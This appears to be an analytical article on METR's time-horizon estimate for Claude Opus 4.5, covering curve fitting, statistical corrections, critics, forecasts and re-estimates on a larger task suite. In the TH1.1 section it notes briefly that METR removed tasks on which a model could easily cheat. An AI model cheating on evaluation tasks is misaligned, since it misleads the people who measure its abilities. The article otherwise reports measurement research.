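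The other two rows depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, counts only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests. A model with a true success rate of 57% on such tasks would still pass two or fewer of six about 22% of the time. The suite probably had no more than seven tasks over 16 hours, and a model with a 29% success rate would fail all seven about 9% of the time. The 22% and 9% figures treat each task as one independent pass or fail. Neither row is strong evidence against the curve, although it is somewhat suspicious that both differ from it so much.

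The dip may have more to do with the subject of the tasks than their length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed every task lasting two to four hours but passed almost 60% of those lasting one to two hours. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Anthropic was cautious about training its models in cybersecurity because the skills can be misused. This is speculation, but it would explain how a Claude model could fail a three-hour task and pass an eight-hour one.

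### How the results flatten the curve

A logistic curve has only two parameters, so it cannot dip at three hours and recover at eight. Fitting one to failures on medium-length tasks and successes on longer ones produces a shallow slope.

Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. Forum readers noticed that Opus 4.5 had failed some tasks shorter than a minute, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed all of them. METR fits the curve by maximizing the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the curve assigns to the observed results. A failure adds ln(1 − p) to this sum, where p is the predicted chance of success. That is −0.69 if p is 50% but −6.9 if p is 99.9%, so one failure at 99.9% lowers the sum as much as ten failures at 50%.

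With a horizon of 289 minutes, the chance of failing a 15-second task is about 0.25% if the slope is 0.85 and about 1.6% if it is 0.585. A few failures on such tasks therefore make the flatter curve much more probable.

A flatter curve can have a longer 50% horizon even if the model is no better. Suppose the data fix the success rate at p₀ for tasks of length t₀. The horizon is then

h = t₀ · (p₀/(1 − p₀))^(1/β)

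Opus 4.5's curve gives a success rate of 71.5% on one-hour tasks, or odds of 2.51 to 1. If we keep that point fixed and raise the slope to 0.85, the 50% horizon becomes

60 × 2.51^(1/0.85) ≈ 177 minutes

and the 80% horizon rises from 27 to about 35 minutes. The two curves agree about one-hour tasks but have very different horizons. The result depends on which point we hold fixed (using two-hour tasks gives about 220 minutes), so this is an illustration of the mechanism and not a new estimate.

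METR demonstrated the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next Opus model. Most of the worked examples in its March 2026 note use that model, because its horizon was the closest to the end of the task suite and depended most on the choice of curve. METR changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the results had improved.

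The same change did not substantially reduce the 50% horizon of any other model, including Opus 4.5. Failures on easy tasks therefore probably did not inflate Opus 4.5's horizon much on the enlarged suite. They may have mattered more in December, because the original suite had fewer long tasks to constrain the curve at long task lengths.

### The regularization mistake

METR also had a mistake in its curve fitting, which METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Its code was supposed to choose the h and β that maximized the log-likelihood. It had instead maximized

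10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The second term penalizes steep slopes. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise in the data. But this one pulled every slope towards zero. A slope of zero would mean that task length made no difference to success, and METR had no good reason to favour that value.

The penalty made every curve slightly too flat, but its effect on the 50% horizon depended on how capable the model was. A strong model passes more than half of the tasks in the suite, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, as in the example above. A weak model fails more than half, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a shorter length. The horizons of models in between changed less. The mistake therefore lengthened the horizons of the newest models and shortened those of the oldest, which would have made progress look slightly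 faster than it was.

METR corrected the mistake by increasing the weight on the log-likelihood from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would lower Opus 4.5's original estimate from 289 to 231 minutes, or 3 hours 51 minutes. METR's own corrected figure for the model comes from the enlarged suite. The slopes calculated from METR's December figures, including the 0.585 for Opus 4.5, are also slightly too low.

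### Other curves

Correcting the penalty doesn't settle whether METR should use a logistic curve with a separate slope for each model. METR tried eleven alternatives. One gives every model the same slope. Another caps the success rate at 99.5%, which makes an occasional failure on a trivial task less improbable under the curve. Others use curves with different shapes, or minimize squared errors instead of maximizing the likelihood, which greatly reduces the influence of predictions near 0% or 100%. Four assume no particular formula, and the simplest estimates the success rate at each task length by averaging over all tasks within a factor of two of that length.

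For recent models, reasonable alternatives reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increased the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 was generally the most sensitive. The full 35% reduction would lower Opus 4.5's December estimate to 188 minutes, only 16% above the 162 minutes METR announced for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But a change of curve would affect GPT-5.1-Codex-Max too, so this comparison exaggerates the uncertainty about which model was ahead.

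To compare the curves, METR removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks, and measured how well it predicted the model's success on the missing family. The logistic curve with a common slope had the smallest errors on both of METR's measures, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information.

This is a good reason to doubt Opus 4.5's unusually low slope. Earlier models mostly had slopes between about 0.77 and 1, judging from the ratios of their 50% to 80% horizons. If Opus 4.5's true slope was closer to that range, its 50% horizon was probably shorter than METR announced, and its 80% horizon longer. The evidence is only moderately strong, because several other curves, including METR's own, predicted almost as well as the one with a common slope.

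The long-run trend depends much less on the choice of curve. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic assumption makes exponential growth almost inevitable, and shows that a model's overall accuracy and a constant slope of 0.7 are enough to reproduce the trend. In the comments, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth, though some of the fits were very poor. Another commenter estimated success rates only from tasks of similar length and got a similar trend with wider intervals. The post's author then leaned towards thinking that the logistic fit did not matter. The METR employee attributed the exponential growth to task lengths in the suite being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores improving at a roughly constant rate.

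Another commenter on *How to game the METR plot* compared Opus 4.5's gains at each task length with the improvement from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The commenter estimated by eye that its success rate was about a month ahead of expectations on 2–4 hour tasks, on schedule on 4–8 hour tasks, and three months ahead on 8–16 hour tasks. Its 50% horizon, however, was four and a half months ahead. The commenter concluded that the model was really one or two months ahead and that much of the jump came from the fitted curve. The individual figures are unreliable because there are so few tasks of each length, but they are consistent with METR's finding that other curves tend to give shorter horizons.

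### Errors in task lengths

Even a perfect curve would give a biased horizon if METR had the task lengths wrong. For most of the longest tasks, METR has only researchers' rough estimates of the length. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, recalled that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human baselines.

METR expects errors in task lengths to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated, just as the top scorers on an exam were luckier than average. When a model passes a supposed 16-hour task that really takes six hours, the fit overstates the model's horizon. The errors have the opposite effect on 80% horizons, which are more sensitive to long tasks that METR recorded as short.

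METR estimated the size of this effect in two ways. It first treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

The second was a statistical method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR cannot remove the errors from its task lengths, but it can add more and see what happens. It created 200 noisier versions of the data at each of several noise levels, refitted the curve to each, and fitted the equation

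horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(bλ)

where λ is the amount of added noise, as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and b is a constant that METR estimates. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon without any noise. For example, if doubling the noise lengthened the horizon by 56%, removing it would shorten the horizon by 36%, since 1/1.56 ≈ 0.64.

That is about what happened to Opus 4.6. The table shows its 50% horizon under four of METR's curves. The first row uses METR's published horizon, and the other uncorrected values follow from the percentage changes METR reported.

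| Curve | Before SIMEX | After SIMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min |
| Logistic with a 99.5% cap | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min |
| Logistic with a common slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min |

The longest horizon in the table is 44% longer than the shortest before the correction, but only 15% longer after it. Much of the apparent disagreement between the curves may therefore come from errors in the task lengths. The common-slope curve hardly changes with the correction, which is another point in its favour.

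The correction is very uncertain, because it extends a trend to a noise level that METR never observed. When METR doubled the noise, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. METR roughly estimates that the best models' 50% horizons should be reduced by 30% to correct for inflation from errors in task lengths, but it cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

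METR found that these errors had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5. Their horizons were well inside the suite's range, where many tasks had human baselines, while Opus 4.5's depended much more on long tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. In his note for METR, Kwa adds his colleague Tom Cunningham's point that if METR systematically misjudged the longest tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

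### What the 80% horizon measures

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, so a change at one end of the curve moves the other. Opus 4.5 had a shorter 80% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was less reliable on half-hour tasks.

Suppose a hypothetical model is tested on equal numbers of 6-minute, 1-hour and 10-hour tasks. An update improves its results on the 10-hour tasks and changes nothing else. The table shows what METR's method would report.

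| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 6-minute tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 10-hour tasks | 10% | 40% |
| 50% time horizon | 46 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 7.4 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

The 80% horizon falls by more than half, although the model is just as reliable on short tasks as before. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks. Opus 4.5's short 80% horizon could be partly a side effect of its success on long tasks.

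Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for this purpose. METR did not use one because the 80% horizon was originally an afterthought, the suite had too few tasks to fit more parameters, and METR wanted a method that was easy to understand. The curve also had to be quick to fit, since reproducing the results takes around 300,000 logistic fits. METR's 80% figures are best treated as a second description of the same curve, not as independent evidence about reliability.

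### A Bayesian reanalysis

A LessWrong post from February 2026, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claims that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. It fits all the models and tasks together using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that depends on how long the task takes humans but can be higher or lower than usual for that length.

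Tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long. If it takes a human 30 minutes, it is as hard for the models as an average task that takes a human 2 hours 21 minutes.

This makes "80% success" ambiguous. The post distinguishes a "typical" horizon, the length at which a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty, from a "marginal" horizon, the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because an unusually easy task can raise the chance of success only from 80% to 100%, while an unusually hard one can lower it almost to zero, so variation in difficulty reduces the average success rate. At 50% the effects balance and the two definitions agree, so the argument does not affect METR's main figure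 for Opus 4.5.

The post originally claimed that METR reports something close to the typical horizon and should report the marginal one. Kwa replied that METR's method is already closer to the marginal definition, since it fits the curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including the hard ones. For a model he took to be Opus 4.5, he compared METR's figure of 42 minutes with the reanalysis's typical horizon of about 110 minutes and marginal horizon of 5 minutes. The post's author conceded that METR's figure was not the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal one.

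Barry agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to report, but his own Bayesian model produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that the post had mistaken errors in estimated task length for real differences in difficulty. For example, if a researcher guesses that a two-hour task takes 30 minutes, the task will seem surprisingly hard for its length. Barry avoided this problem by calculating horizons only for tasks with human baselines. His explanation is plausible, and the post had warned that it treated human times as exact. But the 80% horizon remains very uncertain, because his model puts it above METR's figure and the post's model puts it below.

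The post also tested different curves for the growth in ability over time. Steady exponential growth gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months. Two accelerating curves and one that levels off fitted the enlarged suite's data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The average forecast date for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 with steady growth and November 2027 with one of the accelerating curves.

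### A horizon of 444 billion minutes

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another LessWrong post, contains the most extreme figure anyone derived from Opus 4.5's curve. It measures models against METR's human baseliners, who also failed more often on longer tasks, rather than against a fixed success rate. A model's human-relative horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses the human curve. Below that length, the model is more reliable than the baseliners.

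For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the curves crossed at 440 minutes. For Opus 4.5, they crossed at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years.

The formula explains the jump. Write the log-odds of success as a − b · log₂ t, where t is the task length in minutes, a is the intercept and b is the slope per doubling of task length. Setting the two curves equal gives

log₂ t = (a_model − a_human) / (b_model − b_human)

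The human slope was about 0.38 and Opus 4.5's was about 0.40, so the curves were nearly parallel. Dividing by such a small difference makes the answer extremely sensitive to errors. With an intercept of about 3.31 for Opus 4.5 and 2.55 for the baseliners, the results are:

| Difference in slope | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 520,000 years |
| 0.03 | about 80 years |
| 0.04 | about 1 year |

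METR cannot measure slopes nearly this precisely, and its penalty had already made them slightly too low. The curves also cross far beyond the longest task in the suite, at a length where both give about a four-in-a-million chance of success.

The post warns against taking the number literally. It also recalculates the horizon assuming baseliners succeed on half of all 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% on METR's actual human curve. Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon then falls to 35.9 minutes, below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR thinks its baseliners had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so a better human curve is quite realistic. The measure is not yet useful for comparing models with people, because it can drop from 840,000 years to 36 minutes when the human data improve.

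### Slope or intercept?

The post also prompted a dispute about how Opus 4.5 had improved. One forum user suggested that the flat 80% horizon was a sign of a better intercept, meaning better performance on short tasks. The person who devised the human-relative measure replied that the intercept had instead got slightly worse and the slope had become shallower.

The fitted curves support the second view. The intercept is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task. METR's December figures imply that this success rate was about 96.5% for Opus 4.5 and 98.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 had the longer 50% horizon only because its curve fell more slowly as tasks got longer.

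Forecasters care about this because, if slopes keep getting shallower, models will eventually match the human slope and the human-relative horizon will become infinite. But another commenter found no consistent trend. The 50% horizon was 10.6 times the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5, 8.5 times for DeepSeek R1-0528 and 7.1 times for Grok 4, but the ratio had risen and fallen between 3.5 and 6.8 across OpenAI's models. The post's author replied that the trend in OpenAI's slopes was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04, one-sided), but acknowledged that the trend across all companies was significant only with Opus 4.5 included.

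A trend that depends on Opus 4.5 cannot show that the model's low slope is real. METR found that a common slope predicts better than separate slopes, which is evidence that it is not. The description of the fitted curve is correct, but it is weak evidence about how the model itself improved.

### How far the alternatives lower the estimate

METR concludes that most reasonable changes to its analysis would lower recent models' 50% horizons but leave them inside the published confidence intervals. Opus 4.5's estimate would have to fall by 62%, from 289 minutes to below 109, to leave the December interval. A 35% reduction for the choice of curve and a further 30% for errors in task lengths would still leave it at 131 minutes. Applying both in full would probably lower the estimate too much, since they partly correct the same problem.

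The choice of tasks can affect the estimate more than the choice of curve. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the enlarged suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of RE-Bench problems. Most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%.

The evidence about curves and task lengths favours the lower half of Kwa's range of 3.5 to 6.5 hours, or perhaps slightly below it.

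## How did commentators, critics and forecasters respond?

People began arguing about the estimate as soon as METR announced it. Some took it as evidence that AI progress had sped up, some thought the number was mostly noise, and some concluded that METR's test was no longer hard enough to measure the best models. These views are compatible, and METR's researchers came to hold some version of all three.

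### The first week

In a LessWrong thread about the announcement, one commenter said they had apparently been wrong about AI progress. They had bet Daniel Kokotajlo that time horizons would plateau before reaching eight hours, and now expected to lose. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research.

The result did not settle the bet. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was about three hours short of the eight-hour mark, and if METR's resampled estimates follow a bell curve on each side of it, only about a quarter of them were above eight hours. But to win, the commenter needed progress to stop very soon. The record would rise from 289 minutes to eight hours in about five months if it doubled every seven months, or in about three months if it doubled every four.

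Another commenter replied that people were changing their views too much based on a single data point, given the wide interval and Opus 4.5's smaller gains on other benchmarks.

On 21 December, a user posted METR's page on the work of Kwa and colleagues to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it received 247 points and 193 comments. One commenter had used a tweet-length prompt to ask Opus to add a new kind of search to a hobby project. The commenter thought the job would have taken at least four hours by hand, but Opus finished it in 15 minutes and it worked first time. The anecdote illustrates the difference between human working time and the model's running time, but it is little evidence of how often such requests succeed, since people are less likely to post about ordinary failures.

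The Decoder went a little further than METR and called the result the highest score ever recorded.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly newsletter on AI, joked in late December that METR would need longer tasks. He also wrote, incorrectly, that METR thought the model's true horizon was longer than 4 hours 49 minutes. METR had doubted the upper end of its interval but never said that its central estimate was too low.

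Mowshowitz wrote that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI could do any coding task a person can do. He still found the trend in time horizons frightening, because an AI that automated AI research could quickly overcome its other weaknesses. He also noted that a separate index of AI capabilities, from the research group Epoch AI, had been rising faster since 2024.

He also mentions in his newsletter that METR had found some grading problems and made small corrections to its chart, mainly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those corrections may be why METR's estimates for several other models rose by a few percent around that time.

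### "How to game the METR plot"

The most detailed criticism, *How to game the METR plot*, appeared on LessWrong the same day as the Opus 4.5 result. It called time horizons an excellent idea but said that people relied on them far too heavily, especially in AI safety, and that the chart had probably influenced large investments.

The author's main complaint was that the suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which covers most of the record horizon's rise during 2025 from about one hour to nearly five. The author thought this was far too few to support conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive, whether China is catching up with the United States, or how good any particular model is.

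The topics of those tasks are also public, because METR's paper on HCAST describes each task and lists them in order of length. Most of those between one and a half and three and a half hours involve cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company that wanted a longer horizon could generate similar problems, or pay a contractor to write them, and train its model on those. The author did not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. AI companies have commercial reasons to train on such work, and OpenAI had said that it was targeting these skills in its Codex models. But if METR tests the skills that companies are training hardest, its results may not carry over to other work.

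The author argued that a time horizon tells us little beyond a model's overall accuracy, since accuracy and a fixed slope are enough to reproduce METR's trend.

This follows from the way METR fits its curve. Let y be 1 for a passed attempt and 0 for a failed one, let w be the attempt's weight, and write a for β ln h, so that p = σ(a − β ln t). The derivative of the weighted log-likelihood with respect to a is

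Σ w(y − p)

It must be zero at the maximum, so

Σ wy = Σ wp

The fitted curve therefore always predicts the same weighted number of passes as the model achieved. If the slope is fixed, a longer horizon raises the predicted chance of success on every task, so only one horizon gives that total. For a given total, the particular tasks the model passed can affect the horizon only by changing the slope.

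The same equation gives a rough idea of how much a few tasks matter. The 14 tasks between one and four hours long span two doublings, or seven tasks per doubling. If tasks are about as common at nearby lengths and the slope stays the same, doubling the horizon adds about seven predicted passes, so one extra pass lengthens the horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or about 10%. Opus 4.5's horizon was 67% longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, which works out to about five more passes out of 170 tasks. This calculation ignores task weights and the two models' different slopes.

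### The replies

A METR employee showed with a straight-line fit that the exponential trend does not depend on the logistic curve. Another commenter explained why. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and a model passes 70% of the tasks, its horizon will be close to the length that 70% of the tasks fall below. Any symmetrical curve that drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 will have its midpoint in about the same place.

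This commenter thought the author's real objection was to the logarithmic scale. METR assumes that each doubling of human time is a natural unit of progress, and then finds that models gain these units at a steady rate. The finding isn't circular, because the models could have gained them at an uneven rate.

The author had also claimed that success rates fall neatly with task length only because of the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute. Judging by eye, the author expected the best-fit line to be almost vertical without them. A reader recalculated the trend from METR's data with the SWAA tasks removed. Success still fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 before, but length explained only 51% of the variation, down from 83%. The author conceded that it would have been better to check than to judge by eye.

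Others defended the long-run trend. One commenter agreed that current measurements were noisy and easy to game, but noted that the evidence for exponential growth covered six years and had been replicated on other datasets. This is a good answer to doubts about the trend as a whole, but it does little to address the complaint about the 14 tasks, which concerned conclusions people drew from 2025 alone.

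A reader in the other LessWrong thread found from METR's histograms that Opus 4.5 had improved most on tasks between four and 16 hours, and less on shorter ones. If so, the 14 tasks cannot explain most of its jump. The author replied that each range had too few tasks to show where the progress was. But *How to game the METR plot* had already suggested that luck or overfitting on the longest tasks could raise a horizon even more, and gave Opus 4.5 as an example. The reader was probably right about where the gain came from, but the gain would then still depend on a small group of tasks, including the public RE-Bench problems.

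METR's researchers largely accept the point about training. Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that companies can use any automatically scored task for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. To avoid overstating real-world ability, he wrote, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, and he called doing so hard. Rein told AXRP that METR had chosen software partly because developers focus on it, and called it "basically a legitimate concern" that this choice overestimates what models can do elsewhere. Newsroom America reports the same worry about METR's November 2026 results, because reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where nobody can quickly check the answer.

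None of this shows that any company trained a model specifically for METR's test, and Opus 4.5 would be an odd example of one. Readers estimated that it passed only about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks, the group the author thought would be easiest to target in training.

### What METR's researchers said

AXRP released its interview with Rein on 3 January 2026 and mentioned Opus 4.5's time horizon in the introduction. But Filan and Rein had recorded the interview in late September, two months before the model came out, so Rein's remarks about the trend are a forecast rather than a reaction.

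Filan asked whether time horizons were growing faster than exponentially, and Rein said METR still didn't know. He guessed, with "very low confidence", that growth was still exponential but with a doubling time of four months instead of seven. He called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to 10 or 15 data points. If the four-month trend held, he said, horizons would reach four hours by the end of 2025, eight hours the following spring and 16 hours in the autumn.

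Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was close to his forecast, but this is only weak evidence for the faster trend. Extrapolating from GPT-5's 137 minutes in early August gives about 4 hours 14 minutes for late November with a four-month doubling time, and about 3 hours 16 minutes with a seven-month doubling time. Both are well within METR's confidence interval.

Rein also explained that the team had found the faster trend first. His colleague Ben West drew the first version of the chart in December 2024, using only that year's models, and found a doubling time of four months. The team calculated the seven-month figure later, when it added older models. West had therefore measured the faster trend about a year before some people saw Opus 4.5 as the first sign of a speed-up.

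Rein's account of METR's worries helps explain why the estimate alarmed people. METR's main concern is that AI systems could do most AI research and cause very rapid progress. Rein said that, as a rough guide, he would be much more worried by a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. Opus 4.5's estimate was three doublings short of that, and the upper end of its confidence interval was only one doubling short. But he had become less sure of this threshold after a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, even though they thought they had worked faster.

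Kwa wrote his January note for METR because he thought many people overstated the precision of time horizons and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. He accepted that progress had been fast, and estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, though METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 give about fivefold. But he considered the paper's most important results to be the long-run slope of the trend and the date at which it would reach one month of work.

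He also cautioned that doubling a model's time horizon does not double the amount of work it can automate. A model with twice the time horizon may need half as many human interventions, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

### The press

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, in the AI publication *Transformer*, was much harsher. He argued that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or endanger humanity. He objected that the tasks are contrived, as METR acknowledges, because they involve no other people or agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely punish mistakes. He also accused METR of timing the tasks on a very small, biased sample of its researchers' own peers, and of being less open about this than about the contrived tasks.

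Witkin's first objection is a good reason not to treat a five-hour horizon as five hours of an ordinary job. His second matters less for the trend, because slow workers would lengthen every model's horizon alike. The trend would be wrong only if the bias changed with task length, which is possible because few people completed the longest tasks. "Almost nothing" is still too strong, because large, steady improvement even on contrived software tasks is relevant to whether AI will replace programmers.

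In February 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published Grace Huckins's article *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. METR's Sydney Von Arx told Huckins that people were reading too much into the graph in several ways. The journalist Derek Thompson, who also spoke to METR's staff, thought that with these mistakes corrected, the future looked more chaotic than AI sceptics believe but less economically dramatic than most enthusiasts predict.

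By the end of that month METR had published a higher estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it later corrected to 12 hours, and attention had moved on from Opus 4.5. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a mood that had gone from feverish to panicked. It also attributed to METR the claim that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months, which is the interpretation of "doubling" that Kwa had warned against.

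The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* said that researchers and Wall Street investors studied METR's chart obsessively, and that it was perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say the chart was holding up the global stock market. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, said METR's evaluations had reached an audience far beyond Silicon Valley. The Star (2026), which carried the same feature in April, compared the chart to a Rorschach test. Optimists used it to argue that human-level AI was close, people worried about AI safety took it as evidence of approaching disaster, and chief executives changed their companies' strategies because AI might one day replace whole departments.

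METR's corrected interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Rein had written on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

According to Lee, Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few failures to set an upper bound. This was less true of Opus 4.5. Readers estimated that it had failed every task longer than 16 hours in the original suite. METR's main problem in December was having too few long tasks, and by February the tasks were also becoming too easy.

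### What forecasters did with the estimate

Some people used the result to predict METR's next estimates. The LessWrong commenter who had warned against overreacting expected GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to get long 50% horizons too, because of the suite's mix of tasks rather than a jump in ability. Another reader expected shorter 50% horizons than Opus 4.5's but longer 80% horizons. Lee reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.2 was half the corrected one for Opus 4.6, or about six hours, which favours the first prediction. But a real jump in ability would also have produced a long horizon, so the GPT-5.2 estimate doesn't confirm the commenter's explanation.

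The LessWrong user yrimon also predicted a jump for GPT-5.2, reasoning that OpenAI had trained it for long work tasks and released it early. Afterwards yrimon wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had together caused METR to add tasks to its suite and shortened the doubling time on METR's chart from about 212 days to 128.

Neither claim is correct for GPT-5.2. METR had said in December that it was already updating the suite, and it released the new version in January, before it added GPT-5.2 to the chart. Two models also could not have changed the long-run doubling time so much. The time horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in early 2019 to six hours for GPT-5.2 in late 2025, which is 13.4 doublings in about 82 months, or one every 186 days. The 128-day figure must describe a more recent period, so most of the apparent speed-up comes from comparing two different periods.

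For long-range forecasts, the growth rate matters more than the exact horizon of one model. Kwa's preferred milestone is a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, which the long-run trend reaches in 2030. That is 5.1 doublings above Opus 4.5's estimate. Counting from the model's release, a doubling every seven months would reach the milestone in late 2028, and a doubling every four months would reach it in the summer of 2027. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was only 210 minutes, each date would be about two or three months later.

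The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Witkin. Its forecasts also depend on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that it must shrink eventually, because an AI that could do everything a person can would have an infinite time horizon. But he warned that changing this one assumption can move the project's forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

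A simplified version shows why. Suppose the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, with r below 1. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

T + Tr + Tr² + … = T/(1 − r)

If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each is 5% shorter, this takes 80 months, and if all doublings take the same time, the horizon never becomes infinite.

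These paths are almost identical at first. After eight months, the path whose doublings shorten by 10% is only about 9% ahead of the steady one. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 11 times the lower end, so forecasters could not use the estimate to choose between them.

In November 2026, Naam raised a different problem with forecasts of this kind by comparing them with the length of real research tasks that AI handles inside OpenAI and Google. He used 80% success rates and estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's index. Those estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, while the *AI 2027* scenario's forecast was more than 110 times both companies' figures. Converting between indexes adds error, and 80% horizons are already uncertain, but a gap this large still supports the claim in *How to game the METR plot* that METR's results were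 unlikely to generalize.

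## Did later measurements bear the estimate out?

On 29 January 2026, six weeks after it announced Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, METR published a second estimate for the same model. The figure rose from 289 minutes to 320 (5 hours 20 minutes), and the confidence interval narrowed to 170–729 minutes. Most evidence since then also suggests the December figure was about right, although much of it comes from the same tasks.

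### The same model on a larger suite

METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, which was too short for the newest models. To build the new suite, TH1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and changed 53. The added tasks were not in the original paper but had since passed METR's quality checks. METR generally removed or changed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat on it. METR revised the human completion time for 26 of the changed tasks.

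The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with human baselines fell from six to five, so METR relied more on guesses about how long they take.

The extra tasks still narrowed the interval, raising its lower end from 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 50 minutes and reducing its upper end from 21 hours to 12. In December, METR had said it would be surprised if Opus 4.5's horizon turned out to be more than 20 hours, and the new interval supports that judgement.

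The two estimates are not independent, because 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 come from the old suite. But 66 of those 155 are SWAA tasks, which take a person seconds and so provide little evidence about a five-hour horizon. Of the other 162 tasks in TH1.1, 73 are new, and METR changed up to 53 of the remaining 89. Among the tasks that matter most, the two suites therefore overlap less than the overall count suggests.

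A rough calculation shows how far the estimate could have moved. The two published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.62 and 0.37 for the logarithm of the horizon. If TH1.1 were simply the old suite with more tasks, and the second estimate made full use of the old data, the change between the two would have a standard deviation of

√(0.62² − 0.37²) ≈ 0.50

which is a factor of about 1.6 in the horizon. The actual change was ln(320/289) ≈ 0.10. A change that small would happen only about one time in six, so the close agreement is partly luck. But if the December figure had been wrong by a factor of three, the new tasks would probably have exposed it.

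METR also changed its testing software, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. Opus 4.5's horizon was 270 minutes with the new software and the old tasks. The overall rise of 11% therefore combines a 7% fall on the old tasks with a 19% rise from the change of task suite, and chance contributed to both. METR tested whether the software affected each model's scores and found a significant difference for GPT-4o and o3, but not for Opus 4.5.

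### A smaller lead over GPT-5

METR re-estimated 14 models on TH1.1. The table shows the five most recent ones in its January comparison, with horizons in minutes.

| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

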